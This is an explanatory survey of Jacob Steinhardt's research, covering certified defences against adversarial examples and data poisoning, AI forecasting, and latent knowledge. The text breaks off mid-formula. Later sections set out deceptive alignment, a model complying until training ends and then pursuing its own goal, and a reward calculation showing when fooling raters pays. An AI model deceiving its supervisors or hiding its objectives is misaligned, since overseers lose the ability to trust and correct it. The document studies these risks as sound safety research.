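# Jacob Steinhardt's research, from certified robustness to honesty, forecasting and model understanding

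## Proving that a classifier cannot be fooled, to 2019

Jacob Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher and associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He is also co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI systems. He studied at MIT and took his doctorate at Stanford University under Percy Liang. The Hertz Foundation lists his thesis as *Learning from Untrusted Data*. During his doctorate he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others. The paper lists research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. He then spent four months at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants in AI safety among other fields, and six months at OpenAI before starting at Berkeley in 2019.

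His work up to 2019 mostly concerned robustness, meaning whether a model keeps working when its inputs or training data differ from what its designers expected. Most of these models are neural networks, which pass an input, such as the pixel values of an image, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. The usual function is the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers computed within the network are called activations. A classifier computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures error on example data.

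Such a model can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. It can also fail on an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. In an image, the alteration can be too small for a person to see. To study the problem mathematically, researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to each input value.

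### His reasons for working on robustness

In Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, a podcast interview from around 2021, Steinhardt recalled that he came to the subject by first asking how to specify what an AI system should do. Programmers document a function's purpose in English, but a tool that verifies the function automatically needs a formal description. Translating one into the other took an enormous amount of work and was perhaps impossible, and he gave up because it "seemed way too hard".

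He turned to the looser question of what makes software do what people want. It helps a great deal to know when a program should work and when it should not. Machine learning is poor in this respect because its guarantee of good results holds only if the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data, and nobody can check this by looking at a single input.

His other reason concerned human values. Steinhardt thought the main difficulty in learning them was a lack of feedback. A model in a new situation gets fresh observations of the world, which can correct its predictions, but it may get very little correction about what people want there, especially if it is smarter than they are or acts too fast for them to respond. He was unconvinced that complexity alone would make values hard to learn, since the world is complicated too and models learn about it from data.

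Steinhardt first worked on theoretical models of distribution shift. In the last two years of his doctorate, he began studying adversaries who alter a model's inputs or corrupt its training data.

### Why defences kept breaking

Early defences against adversarial examples tended to fail soon after they were proposed. Their designers tested them against existing attacks, and then someone found a stronger one. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explained this pattern in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* by looking at what the defences optimised.

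Finding the perturbation of an input that most increases a neural network's loss is computationally intractable. Adversarial training, the most common defence, therefore runs a heuristic attack on each training example and trains the model on the result. The loss under that attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training can produce a model that resists this attack but remains vulnerable to a better one.

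A related problem is called gradient masking. Many attacks follow the gradient, which measures how fast a score changes with each input value. Some defences make the gradient small at the training images but leave it large right next to them. For example, a single unit that outputs max(10x − 0.5, 0) has zero slope at x = 0, so an attack that uses only the slope there has no direction to follow, even though the output reaches 0.5 by x = 0.1.

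A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a model's answer on a given input. The proof uses an upper bound on the damage an attack can do. If the right label still wins at that bound, every attack within the budget fails, including attacks nobody has invented yet. An upper bound is also safer to minimise during training, because a loose bound makes the network look worse than it is, so training moves away from weights where the bound is loose. A certified defence is a training method that produces a model together with certificates.

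Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. The usual measure therefore counts an image as a success only if the model labels it correctly and has a certificate for it.

### From a linear classifier to a neural network

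The simplest certificate needs only arithmetic. For example, a classifier that takes two values, x₁ and x₂, with weights (2, −1) computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers according to its sign. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε = 0.1, they can move the score by at most 0.3. To lower it that far, they lower x₁ by 0.1, which takes off 0.2, and raise x₂ by 0.1, which takes off another 0.1. An input with a score of 0.5 would still score at least 0.2, so the attacker cannot change the answer. An input with a score of 0.2 gets no certificate, because the same attack takes its score to −0.1. In general, the largest possible change in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

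In a neural network the slopes vary from place to place. Raghunathan and colleagues treated the case of one hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between the input and the final scores. Let f(x) be the score of some wrong label minus the score of the right one, so that an attack succeeds when it pushes f above zero. Anyone who walks in a straight line from the original input x to an altered input x′ accumulates the slopes met on the way, and every point of the walk lies within the budget. Hence

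f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁

where ∇f is the gradient, ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values, and the maximum runs over all inputs within the budget. This is the linear rule again, with the steepest slopes anywhere in the neighbourhood in place of fixed weights. It avoids gradient masking because it does not rely on the slope at x alone.

The maximum is still too hard to compute directly, so the authors loosened it. With one hidden layer, f(x) = vᵀσ(Wx), where W holds the first-layer weights, σ is the ReLU and v is the difference between the second-layer weights of the two labels. The slope of a ReLU is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. The gradient thus depends on the input only through the pattern of units that are on. The authors let each unit's slope take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not some permitted input produces that combination. Writing s for these slopes, and t for a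 list of numbers between −1 and 1 that takes care of the absolute values, they had to maximise

tᵀ Wᵀ diag(v) s

over all s and t. The input has dropped out of the problem. What remains resembles MAXCUT, the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, which is NP-hard: no known method solves every case efficiently.

MAXCUT does have a famous approximation, which Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995, and the authors adapted it. Rescale s to run from −1 to 1, and stack the number 1, t and s into one long vector y. The quantity to maximise then depends only on products of pairs of entries of y, which form a matrix P = yyᵀ. The relaxation drops the demand that P come from an actual vector. It allows any positive semidefinite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, whose diagonal entries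 are at most 1. More candidates can only raise the maximum, so the result is still a valid upper bound, and the new problem is convex, which means that standard solvers can find its true optimum. The certificate reads

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩

where M is a matrix built from the weights and ⟨M, P⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and sums. Because the last term does not involve x, one solution for each pair of labels serves every image.

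A bound of this kind is of little use on a network that ignored it during training, so the authors added it to the training loss. Solving a semidefinite program at every step would have been far too slow. Here they used duality, which replaces the maximum over P by a minimum over a new list of numbers c. For any c at all,

⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cⱼ, 0)

where D is the number of rows of M and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. The inequality follows from splitting M into M − diag(c) and diag(c) and bounding each part separately. Training can therefore adjust c along with the weights, at the cost of computing a leading eigenvector, and a valid certificate exists at every moment of training even if c is not yet optimal.

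On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with 500 hidden units misread 4.2% of the unaltered test images. Its error rose to about 15% under projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient. The certificate guaranteed that no attack with ε = 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white, could push the error above 35%. The worst-case error at that ε was therefore between about 15% and 35%.

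Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, working independently with bounds from linear programs, certified a lower error of at most 26% for a network of the same shape. Their method also extended to deeper networks, including a four-layer one with at most 5.7% error. Certification at this stage worked only on models trained for the specific certificate. The semidefinite bound gave 93% error on the network that Kolter and Wong had trained, and their bound gave 99% on the network trained with the semidefinite one.

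### A tighter bound for networks it had not trained

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang addressed that dependence in a follow-up paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). They noted that one new paper had by then defeated seven defences published at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They described the network itself instead of bounding the gradient. The statement z = max(x, 0) is equivalent to three conditions: z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0. These involve at most products of two variables, so the same relaxation works for any number of layers.

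The semidefinite program can give tighter bounds than a linear program because it accounts for hidden units depending on the same inputs, while the linear program bounds each unit separately. In one example, a network has two inputs, each between −ε and ε, and two hidden units, max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and max(x₁ − x₂, 0). The attacker wants to make the sum of the two units large. With ε = 0.1, the true maximum is 0.2, the linear program's bound is 0.3, and the semidefinite program's bound is about 0.24. The advantage grows with the size of the network. For a network with random weights, d inputs and m hidden units, the linear bound grows like md and the semidefinite bound like m√d + d√m.

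The authors compared the methods on 1,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1. None of the three networks had been trained against the new bound.

| | Network from the first 2018 paper | Network trained with linear programs | Four-layer network with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under the PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Upper bound, new semidefinite method | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Upper bound, linear programs | 97% | 22% | 100% |
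| Upper bound, first 2018 paper | 35% | 93% | does not apply |

The first column settles much of what the earlier paper had left open. The network had been more robust than its certificate could show, and at least 15 of the 35 percentage points came from looseness in the proof. The last column matters more for practice, since people actually used adversarial training, which had come without useful guarantees at this budget. The method was slow, however. Each image took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, so a thousand images would take more than two weeks on one such machine.

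### Corrupted training data

An attacker who cannot change a model's inputs may still be able to add to its training data, for instance by opening fake user accounts. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies defenders who discard outliers and then train on the remaining data. Its algorithm repeatedly finds the data point that would hurt the current model most without being discarded, then updates the model in response. This gives an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do. The collected points also form an attack, and the gap between the damage it does and the upper bound shows how tight the bound is. The bound is approximate because it assumes that training and test error stay close and that discarding outliers does little harm to the clean data.

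The results depended heavily on the data. When the defender knew the true centre of each class and the attacker added poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified error was at most 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. A real defender has to estimate the centres from poisoned data, and the error on ones and sevens then reached 40%. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offered the method as a way to assess defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) later presented attacks that defeated filtering defences of this kind.

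*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that learning is possible even when most of the data are bad. Because the bad data might be a perfectly coherent imitation of good data, the method produces a short list of answers, with a guarantee that at least one is accurate. Steinhardt gave Imbue the example of a dataset of which two-thirds may be corrupt. If it splits into three equal parts that all look reasonable, the learner trains three models, one of which is right. The method works because corrupt points that resemble the good data can bias the result only a little, while those that differ sharply form a separate cluster. A few verified data points, roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates, are enough to pick the right model from the list.

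This line of work began with his interest in human values. He expected that learning what people want would require a lot of human data containing errors, so he wanted something like an error-correcting code for human answers. In the interview he acknowledged that the practical significance of the result for mostly corrupt data was unclear.

### Larger models, and attacks outside the budget

The certificates of 2018 covered small networks on small images, and even the better bound left a gap of nine points on the four-layer network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have since scaled one family of certified image classifiers to between one and two billion parameters, while most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. Accuracy remains modest. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified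 accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection for changes of up to 1.5 in straight-line distance across all pixels, against 72.3% accuracy on unaltered images. For changes limited separately at each pixel, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that training with tighter relaxations gives consistently worse results than training with crude interval arithmetic, so the leading methods now combine the crude bounds with adversarial training.

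Even at larger scale, a certificate covers only perturbations within a fixed budget. In their second 2018 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues called guarantees for small perturbations "sufficient but not necessary" for safety against real adversaries. Their own examples suggest that such guarantees are not sufficient either, because many successful attacks make plainly visible changes or reword a text without altering its meaning, and these certificates do not cover them.

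*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), by Kang, Sun and colleagues including Steinhardt, took up that problem by experiment. The group did part of the work at OpenAI, where Steinhardt came to favour large experiments. They built a test from six attacks that defenders were not supposed to train on. Four were new: one altered images in the compressed JPEG format, two drew fog and snow in the most damaging places, and one overlaid a striped texture. For each attack, they measured a model's accuracy at six strengths and expressed it as a percentage of the best accuracy that training against that attack could achieve. They then averaged the results for the six attacks into a single score. Unlike a certificate, a high score gives no guarantee against attacks outside the test.

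They trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Ordinary training scored 14.0 on the unforeseen attacks, and adversarial training with a per-pixel budget of 4 out of 255 brightness levels raised that to 42.3. Increasing the budget to 32 lowered the score to 31.8, even though the score against the per-pixel attack used in training rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so a test using only that attack would have shown an improvement.

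Training against perturbations limited by straight-line distance gave the highest score of any single attack, 50.7, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.7% to 76.8%. Training against both kinds of perturbation together doubled the computation and raised the score only to 50.9. Some methods helped without adversarial training. AugMix, which blends random alterations of each training image, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy. Pre-training a larger network on about a billion images, roughly a thousand times as much data, raised its score only from 13.4 to 19.0.

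## Measuring and forecasting AI progress, 2019 to 2024

In an interview with Imbue dated 17 June 2021, Steinhardt said he was "really obsessed with this idea of measurement", because he thought accuracy on a test set was a very limited measure and wanted to know how the abilities and weaknesses of AI systems were changing over time.

### Why he turned to measurement

Steinhardt's six months at OpenAI changed how he did experiments. The lab's Clarity team had built tools for visualizing what the units in a vision model respond to, and he tried them on models the team had not designed them for. The tools produced few meaningful pictures for models trained on a cut-down version of ImageNet, but much better ones for models trained on the full dataset. He concluded that large-scale effects often do not appear at small scale, a theme of his 2022 essay series "More Is Different for AI".

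GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, also surprised Steinhardt. He had taken up robustness partly because models did badly on data unlike their training data, and GPT-3 seemed to overcome much of this problem through the sheer quantity of its training data. He was also influenced by research on scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the resources spent on it. In classical statistics, a general method working with d variables might need 2ᵈ times as much data to halve its error, which is infeasible when d is a million. For neural networks, even one of the worst rates he had seen required only about 2²⁰, or a million, times the resources. Model sizes were then growing about tenfold a year, a pace that would give a millionfold increase in six years, although he doubted that such growth would last.

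In March 2020 Steinhardt put machine learning aside for three months to work on Covid-19. So many people were trying to help that the best ideas did not clearly stand out in time. He told Imbue that the people who matter most in a crisis are those who prepared for it, such as the researchers who had spent a decade developing mRNA vaccines.

Steinhardt took climate science as a model for that kind of preparation. Temperature records showed a warming trend before heatwaves and fires made it obvious, and they later helped people see extreme weather as part of the trend. He wanted similar records for AI, with forecasts of each measure and some idea of whether it would change smoothly or jump. He worried more about jumps because nobody could plan for them.

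He gave these as reasons for new interests and did not say that they led him to leave certified defences. None of the titles of the 20 posts from April 2022 to March 2025 under his username, jsteinhardt, on the LessWrong forum suggests that explanation either. The link is therefore an inference. His remark about GPT-3 supports it best, because more data had eased the problem of unfamiliar data, which he had expected to need special methods. However, GPT-3 offered no protection against deliberate attacks.

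### Two benchmarks and a forecasting contest

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks used to compare models. Steinhardt's group released two that became standard for language models. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. MATH contains competition math problems that the model has to solve without answer choices. Steinhardt gave most of the credit for the group's datasets to his student Dan Hendrycks, who had been collecting them since before Steinhardt arrived at Berkeley. In August 2021 the best accuracy on MATH was 6.9%, and at least one person told the group that the test was pointless because it was far too hard for models.

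That month the group commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best result on four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Besides MMLU and MATH, the contest covered Something Something v2, which tests video recognition, and accuracy under adversarial attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

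| Benchmark and date | Hypermind forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% (made in 2021) | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% (as of July 2022) | 86.4% |

In 2022 the results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that forecasters had given a 90% probability. The MATH result depended on timing, because Google released its Minerva model on the day the forecasts closed. If Minerva had come out a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, below the forecast. But progress on MATH continued to outpace the forecasts, and by June 2023 the best score had passed the 52% predicted for 2025.

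Robustness was the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. The evidence was thin, since the shortfall was less than four points and the forecasters had considered such a result possible. His review the next year covered only MATH and MMLU, so it did not show whether the shortfall had continued.

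Steinhardt judged himself more harshly than he judged the forecasters. Their prediction of 52% on MATH by 2025 had seemed wild to him in 2021, and he suspected that most machine learning researchers would have guessed lower, although none had put a number on record. He considered whether the forecasters had not tried hard enough, since the average payout was about $20 per question, and noted that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH performance in 2026 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that worked without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

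Steinhardt took this as a reason to expect human-level AI sooner as well. In an exchange in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, the forecaster Eli Lifland urged him not to conclude too much from a few results. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, had found weak evidence that forecasters instead overestimated progress.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. His *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH result came in at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. He ranked the Metaculus crowd level with himself or slightly ahead, followed by two groups from a separate tournament, first AI experts and then "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of forecasting in general), with Hypermind last. That tournament had asked only about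 2024 and 2030, so he had to judge its forecasts against newer ones instead of results.

He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had expected a gain of about 14 points on MATH, and the actual gain was about 18. He had foreseen most of the sources of that gain but forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data.

The AI experts' strong results changed Steinhardt's mind about them. The year before, he had judged experts by their remarks in hallway conversations. He now thought they could forecast well when they had to give numbers and had some training and incentive. The experts' advantage over superforecasters may not extend beyond AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored 38 questions from the same tournament, on subjects including AI, climate, nuclear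 war and pandemics, and found the two groups equally accurate overall.

### The GPT-2030 forecast

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Steinhardt applied what he had learned to large models as a whole, predicting what a 2030 system, which he called "GPT2030", would be like. He thought people usually forecast by taking today's best system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable, which leads them to underestimate progress in a fast-moving field. He preferred to measure the past rate of progress, extend it forward, and then look for reasons it might speed up or slow down.

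He first forecast speed, expecting GPT2030 to run at five times human speed, with a middle range of 0.5 to 20 times. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 500 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In April 2023 GPT-4 wrote 370 words a minute and the smaller GPT-3.5 wrote 1,200. A developer could also replace k³ copies of a model with a single one that runs k² times faster. With k = 5, a model that ran at five times human speed would run at 125 times human speed, while the total amount of work would fall to a fifth.

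The number of copies follows from the cost of training. An organisation that can afford to train a model has enough computing power to run many copies of it afterwards. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and producing one token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so

3.1 × 10²³ / 3.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ tokens

which at 500 tokens a minute is about 3,400 years of human thinking. Steinhardt projected that training in 2030 would use about 33,000 times as much computation. Under the scaling rule then in favour, the best model size grows with the square root of training computation, so the amount of work a developer could buy for the cost of training would grow by the same square root, or about 180 times. GPT-3 had also been four times too large for its training budget, and correcting for that gave 2.5 million years. He lowered the estimate to 1.8 million, mainly because developers might run short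 of text to train on, and gave a range of 0.4 to 10 million.

Steinhardt wrote that GPT2030 could do this work in 2.4 months at five times human speed. That holds only if the developer can use as much computation in 2.4 months as the training run did. His first version also stated that 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed could each do a year's work in three days. The researcher Tom Davidson noticed that the number of copies was wrong, and Steinhardt corrected it. Steinhardt's own rule gives 14,400 copies.

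Early evidence on speed came from a reader, who reported that a new version of GPT-4 ran at about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after its release in late 2023 and later at about 1,200. These rates are between two and six times Steinhardt's figure for human thought. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a research task from July 2026. An AI system had three subagents working within two minutes and gave an answer citing 212 sources after five, while a human forecaster might take weeks. This supports the claim about speed, but it doesn't test the forecast about a million copies because it involved only three subagents.

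His prediction for mathematics has held up best. He expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. He gave even odds that it would beat the median member of one university's mathematics faculty, on both success and speed, at proving five theorems drawn at random from a combinatorics journal. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* mentions dozens of lesser-known theorems that AI had proved by the middle of that year. Four years before 2030, AI systems were already producing mathematics beyond the standard he set, although none of this is the contest he described and a mathematician worked on the Riemann proof.

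Steinhardt was more cautious about autonomy. He guessed that GPT2030 could work for the equivalent of several human days before someone had to reset or redirect it. One reader objected that a model able to work reliably for a day on many kinds of task would soon learn to work for months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post, supports this objection by arguing that most projects taking months or years can be split into tasks of a few weeks. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that by early March, a January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete half the time was already too low. His guess for 2030 therefore looks conservative, at least for software.

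He predicted that in machine learning research, models would run experiments and write up the results while people chose the questions. He later said on LessWrong that research engineers were reporting a threefold speed-up from AI assistants. Others doubted the figure, and he agreed that it applied to writing code and not to progress in algorithms, because researchers still had to wait for their experiments to run. He had listed the cost of experiments as one of GPT2030's limits.

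Steinhardt claimed that copies of a model can share what they learn, so a million of them could gather 2,500 years of experience in a day. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* points out that this figure depends on the estimates of speed and number of copies, so an error in either carries over. The claim also met a stronger objection from a reader, who argued that a person who studies for years looks for gaps in their knowledge and works to fill them, while a chatbot learns only from the questions users happen to ask. This objection is weaker for hacking, because Steinhardt expected a model to practise on open-source code and check for itself whether an attack worked. On hacking, some readers argued instead that defenders could use the same model to find and repair their own weaknesses, and others replied that many organisations never install the repairs.

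A researcher posting on Twitter as xuan questioned the whole method. Experiments had shown that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4, often learn shortcuts instead of general procedures, and xuan did not see how more data or computation could change that. Others replied that these studies tested models without the tools people use with them, and that seven years was long enough to find a better type of network. Xuan accepted the second point but thought forecasters who were relying on new methods should say so. What models achieved in mathematics in 2026 is evidence against xuan's doubt that they would become superhuman, but it does not show that scale alone was responsible.

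Readers also noticed that the post discussed misuse but not the risk that a model might pursue its own goals. Steinhardt addressed that risk in two more posts in October and November 2023.

### Language models as forecasters

In 2022 Steinhardt's group released Autocast, a benchmark for training models to predict world events. Models were then much worse at this than people, but he said the same had been true of the MATH benchmark a year earlier. In February 2024 he, Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and Chen Yueh-Han presented a stronger system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*.

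The system first uses a language model to turn the question into search queries, collect news articles, discard the irrelevant ones and summarise the rest. Models then use the summaries to write arguments for and against the event before giving a probability. One of these models had extra training on earlier answers that had beaten the human crowd. Finally, the system averages several of these forecasts, giving less weight to outliers. The team tested it on questions from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not remember the answers.

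They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The system averaged 0.179 and the human crowd 0.149, so the system achieved about 70% of the crowd's improvement over always answering 0.5. It did slightly better than the crowd on questions where the crowd was unsure.

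By 2026 the best AI forecasters had caught up with much stronger opponents, teams of professional forecasters. In Metaculus tournaments, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, with the professionals' answers hidden from the bots. A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals won. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, when the margin of error included zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, again not clearly different from zero. Four individual professionals still beat every bot. Combining forecasts, the last step in the 2024 system, helped only while the team was small, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

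The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026, on weaker evidence. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, whose current prices the AI systems can see. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the systems may largely be repeating those prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in this, but *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market price they were shown.

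Whether AI will become much better than the best human forecasters is still open. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters on geopolitical events, because much of what happens is random and people are already close to the limit. The near-ties of 2026 fit this prediction, but they would also occur if AI were on its way past human level.

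*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to score because nobody can see what would have followed the election result that didn't happen.

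## Honesty and latent knowledge in language models, 2022 to 2024

Forecasts that extend past trends, as Steinhardt's did, give little warning of an ability that appears suddenly. He wrote about this problem in 2022 in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of essays on his blog, Bounded Regret. Deception was one of the abilities that worried him most, and his group began looking inside language models for correct answers that the models did not give.

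### Engineering, philosophy and sudden change

Steinhardt contrasted two ways of thinking about the risks of machine learning, which he called Engineering and Philosophy. Engineers start from current systems and work on problems that are already serious or look likely to get worse. Philosophers reason about very advanced systems, often through thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. Both groups worry about models failing on unfamiliar data, but philosophers tend to expect that more data will fix ordinary failures, much as Steinhardt had seen happen with GPT-3. They worry more about situations where people could not provide the data even in principle.

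Steinhardt had started out mostly on the engineering side, but he now thought that most machine learning researchers underrated philosophy. He also thought that philosophers still underrated data. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) borrows the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 argument that changes in quantity can produce unexpected changes in kind. GPT-3, for example, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to. In grokking, another example, small networks learning mathematical rules fitted their training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps but failed almost every test. Their test accuracy rose suddenly after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million.

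He counted four such shifts in the field, around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He argued that extrapolation undermines itself, because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. He acknowledged that his list probably suffered from selection bias.

A reader objected that all of this evidence came from engineering and none of it showed that philosophers were better at predicting sudden changes. Steinhardt replied that he considered neither approach superior. He said that machine learning researchers relied about 95% on data and 5% on philosophy, and he recommended something closer to an even split, though his own was 70 to 30 in favour of data. His reply did not provide evidence that thought experiments predict well.

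Steinhardt proposed thought experiments as a guide to future systems, alongside current systems and humans. *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* works through one called deceptive alignment. Suppose a model in training plans far ahead and has a different objective from its designers'. If it acts on that objective, training will change the model. Its best plan is therefore to do what the designers reward until training ends, then pursue its own objective once it is in use.

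Steinhardt at first found this "pretty crazy and implausible", because it requires long-term planning and an understanding of the training process, and models were bad at both. He came to discount that reaction, since such abilities could emerge with scale. But he still doubted the story as written, because a model that really shared its designers' objective would do equally well in training, and a model would probably learn what its designers wanted before it could plan far ahead. He took from it the practical lesson that good results in training do not show how a model will behave later, which made him more interested in supervising a model's internal process as well as its outputs.

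One reader found the argument too far removed from any real system and saw no reason to expect self-awareness or deception to emerge in training. Similarly, Steinhardt's biggest disagreement with the philosophers was that he thought well-chosen experiments on current systems could reveal a lot about future ones.

### Why deception became a priority

Steinhardt was already looking for a way to measure machine deception when he spoke to Imbue in 2021. His example was a system that chooses articles for a newsfeed. Researchers could record whether people click on an article after one second, ask them whether they like it after 30 seconds of thought, and ask again a week later, when they may have realised it was fake. They could then see whether a system trained on quick judgements also satisfies people who have had longer to think, or always ends up fooling them at some point. He said there were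 no very good measures of this yet.

In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, published in February 2023, Steinhardt set out two principles for predicting new abilities in models. The first is that an ability is likely to emerge if it would lower a model's training loss, even if current models show little of it. The second is that complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as models grow and train on more and better data. For example, writing out intermediate reasoning makes large models more accurate but small models less accurate, because errors in the small models' reasoning lead to wrong answers.

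Steinhardt defined deception as fooling a human supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns an equal or better reward. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. In an early example, ChatGPT often claimed not to know answers that it did know. Both principles suggested that deception would increase. Wherever human raters make mistakes, a model can raise its reward by fooling them. Fooling raters takes detailed knowledge of them, which models could gain from more feedback and longer conversations.

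He also thought that blatant deception could appear abruptly. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7, and a good honest answer gets 6, while a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody notices the deception and 1 if someone does. If the model escapes notice with probability p, deception scores 6.5p + (1 − p) on average, which exceeds 6 only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. A model would therefore go from never deceiving raters to always deceiving them as its chance of success rose from 90% to 92%. In practice the change would be more gradual, because the chance of success varies from question to question.

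Steinhardt thought it more than 50% likely that deception and long-term planning would both lead future models to exploit flaws in their rewards. He called for work on making language models more honest, especially where human raters cannot check the answers.

### Finding answers without labels

His group had published a first attempt two months earlier. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues, including Steinhardt, tried to read the answers to yes-or-no questions from a model's activations. By "latent knowledge" they meant what a model represents internally, whether or not it states it. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to earn high ratings from people may produce errors that they cannot detect. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), therefore uses neither the model's stated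 answers nor human labels.

The researchers first turn each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in their answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true. The researchers then feed both texts to the model and record its activations, usually at the last token of the last layer.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract each set's average from every activation in that set. They also put the activations on a common scale. This step is called normalisation.

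They then train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The model itself does not change. Writing φ(x) for the normalised activations of a text x, the probe computes

p(x) = σ(θᵀφ(x) + b)

where θ is a list of weights, b is a single number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output is meant to be the probability that the text is true. With x⁺ for the "Yes" text and x⁻ for the "No" text, training minimises the sum of two losses:

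consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

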